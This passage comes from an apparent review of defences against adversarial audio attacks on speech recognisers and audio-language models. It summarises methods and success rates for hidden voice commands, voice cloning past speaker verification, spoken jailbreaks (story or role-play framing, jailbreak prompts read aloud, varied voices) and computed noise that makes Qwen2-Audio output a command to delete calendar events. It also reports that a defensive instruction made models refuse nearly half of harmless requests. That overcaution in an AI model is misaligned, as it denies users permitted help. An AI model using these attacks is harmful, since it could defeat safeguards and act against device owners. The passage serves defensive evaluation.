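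False alarms probably wouldn't affect all users equally. If a voice is already hard to recognise because of an accent or background noise, a little extra distortion is more likely to change the transcript. Short commands are also more prone to false alarms. If LPC changes "stop" to "stuff", three edits divided by five characters give a CER of 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.38 for DeepSpeech. The same mistake in a 40-character sentence gives a CER of 0.075.

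A system could reduce false alarms by running the detector only on commands that could do harm. If one command in 50 unlocks a door or moves money, only 200 of 10,000 commands need checking, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces two false alarms instead of 100. The system could ask the user to confirm any command that triggers an alarm.

Hussain and colleagues recommend Mel inversion for user-facing systems. Legitimate commands greatly outnumber attacks, so false alarms must be extremely rare, and under that constraint Mel inversion caught the most adaptive attacks. The choice of transformation makes little difference against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. At a threshold that flagged no clean clips, all five transformations caught a very high share of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with the imperceptible attack.

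The detector did worse with LPC than with Mel inversion, which seems slightly odd given the transcripts. With a perturbation limit of 500, transcripts after LPC were further from the attacker's phrase (mean CER of 0.51, compared with 0.44 after Mel inversion), which should have made the attacks easier to detect. LPC may also change the transcripts of clean speech more, so fewer attacks stand out. The recommendation is reasonable on the evidence, but with 100 clean clips, performance at very low false-alarm rates depends on the few clips whose transcripts changed most.

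### Attacks carried by the speech itself

Someone who shouts "open the door" through a window needs no perturbation. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly and the reconstruction preserves the words, so the two transcripts agree. The system has to stop this attack another way, such as by checking who is speaking or asking for a code.

A cloned voice can defeat speaker verification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *ClearMask* that a typical voice-synthesis system combines the desired words with features from a short sample of the victim's voice to produce a Mel spectrogram, which a vocoder turns into sound. Extracting another Mel spectrogram and inverting it therefore treats the fake much like any other recording. The rebuilt audio may be rougher, but it should contain the same words in a similar voice, which gives a transcript detector no basis for flagging it.

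An attacker can also use resynthesis to disguise a command. Hussain and colleagues describe *Hidden Voice Commands*, a 2016 attack that uses inverse feature extraction. The attacker extracts acoustic features from a spoken command and builds a new sound with similar features. The recogniser still transcribes the command, but people hear something closer to random noise and may not realise that it contains an instruction.

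Mel inversion extracts the same kind of features and builds another sound from them, so there is no obvious reason it would remove the command. LPC also keeps the command if it remains in the broad spectral envelope. Some of these commands might fail after a second reconstruction, because an attacker who makes the speech as unintelligible as possible leaves the recogniser little margin for error. WaveGuard's experiments tested four other attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how often this one would get through.

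### Harmful requests to audio-language models

An audio-language model takes in sound and responds as a chatbot would, without necessarily transcribing the sound first. Qwen2-Audio, for example, connects Whisper's audio encoder to a large language model. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around these refusals by jailbreaking the models. The harmful part is often what the speaker says, which a good reconstruction is supposed to preserve.

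Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into speech and played them to ten openly available models. They tested VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the audio, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful as defences. The first six rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the models.

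| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Many voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Many kinds of audio processing | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
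| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Framing the request as a story worked more than five times as often as asking plainly. This framing took about five seconds to prepare, compared with around an hour for each of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, and needed no access to the model's parameters. An attacker who can persuade a model to answer this way has little reason to compute a perturbation, and removing perturbations doesn't address this attack.

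The two attacks that try many versions count as successful if any version works, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others. The first of these varies features such as accent, emotion, age and language. LPC with noise excitation would remove some of this variation by discarding pitch, but it would leave the language and much of the accent. Feng and colleagues didn't test resynthesis, so we don't know whether it would help.

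The second changes the audio with ordinary processing, including added noise, pitch changes and codec compression, and it tripled the success rate of plainly spoken requests. Such processing is therefore a problematic defence, because it can apparently also turn a refusal into an answer. Part of the increase comes from having several attempts, but a defender should still check whether reconstruction makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

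The defensive instruction lowered the average success rate, which includes plainly spoken requests, from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Feng and colleagues measured those refusals without any attack, so ordinary users would encounter them too.

### Preprocessing in front of audio-language models

Computed perturbations also work on audio-language models, where preprocessing can help defend against them. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed short noises that contained no spoken command but made Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". When they fed the noise directly into the model, the model produced the exact phrase every time, even when the noise's peak amplitude was limited to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

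They then played noises through a laptop speaker and recorded them on a phone. An attack computed without allowing for playback never worked. Its success rate rose to 70% when it allowed for time shifts and missing frequency bands, and to 100% when it also allowed for background noise.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested three kinds of preprocessing on the noise for "Hey Qwen". The attack had not been designed to withstand any of them.

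| Preprocessing | Noise fed in directly | Noise recorded by phone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise removal at half strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise removal at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec, the neural codec, was the most effective defence. The attack succeeded only at the highest bit rate, which is consistent with the extra codebooks restoring more of the perturbation. But these figures come from ten runs of the model per setting and only one target phrase, so they don't show how well the defence would work against other perturbations. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about the preprocessing could account for it when computing the perturbation, as they themselves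 had done for the effects of playing the noise in a room. Prescott and colleagues' attacks through EnCodec's quantiser support that concern.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that AAC, MP3 and a method called Audio Turbulence were almost useless against what it terms a weak adversary, whose attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The paper suggests that safety training had neglected this kind of attack. Better reconstruction can't stop attacks that work without a perturbation, and the paper notes that some of the carrier recordings jailbroke the model without one.

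The two studies don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues made the model output a phrase from noise that contained none of its words, so the attack depended entirely on a precise pattern. In *AudioJailbreak*, some of the recordings apparently succeeded because of their content.

WaveGuard's detector would also need changing for these models. It compares two transcripts, but a chatbot can give differently worded answers to the same recording, so a high CER between answers wouldn't necessarily indicate an attack. A defender could instead ask the model to transcribe the original and reconstructed audio. This might catch a hidden "Hey Qwen", but a spoken request for harmful instructions would produce two matching transcripts.

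### Perturbations that protect the speaker

Resynthesis and speech enhancement can also weaken the perturbations that people add to their own recordings to prevent transcription or voice cloning. *De-AntiFake* tested this with three protection methods and several voice-cloning systems. Without purification, one speaker-verification system accepted about a tenth of the clones made from protected recordings. The best of WaveGuard's transformations raised this to about a quarter. The diffusion purifier AudioPure removed much of the protection, raising acceptance to about 60%.

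Newer protection methods are designed to withstand reconstruction by changing features of the speech instead of adding noise to the finished waveform. In *RoVo*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) alter the internal values from which a neural codec generates speech, because they found that enhancement software easily removes ordinary perturbations. AudioShield makes similar changes using its autoencoder. After smoothing or downsampling, it still prevented accurate transcription of about 75% to 91% of recordings on four commercial services. These tests by Jin and colleagues are easier to withstand than a full reconstruction, but the approach makes sense because a change that resembles speech is harder to separate from speech, which is also why Mel inversion preserves a cloned voice. Attackers can use the same approach, as *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does.
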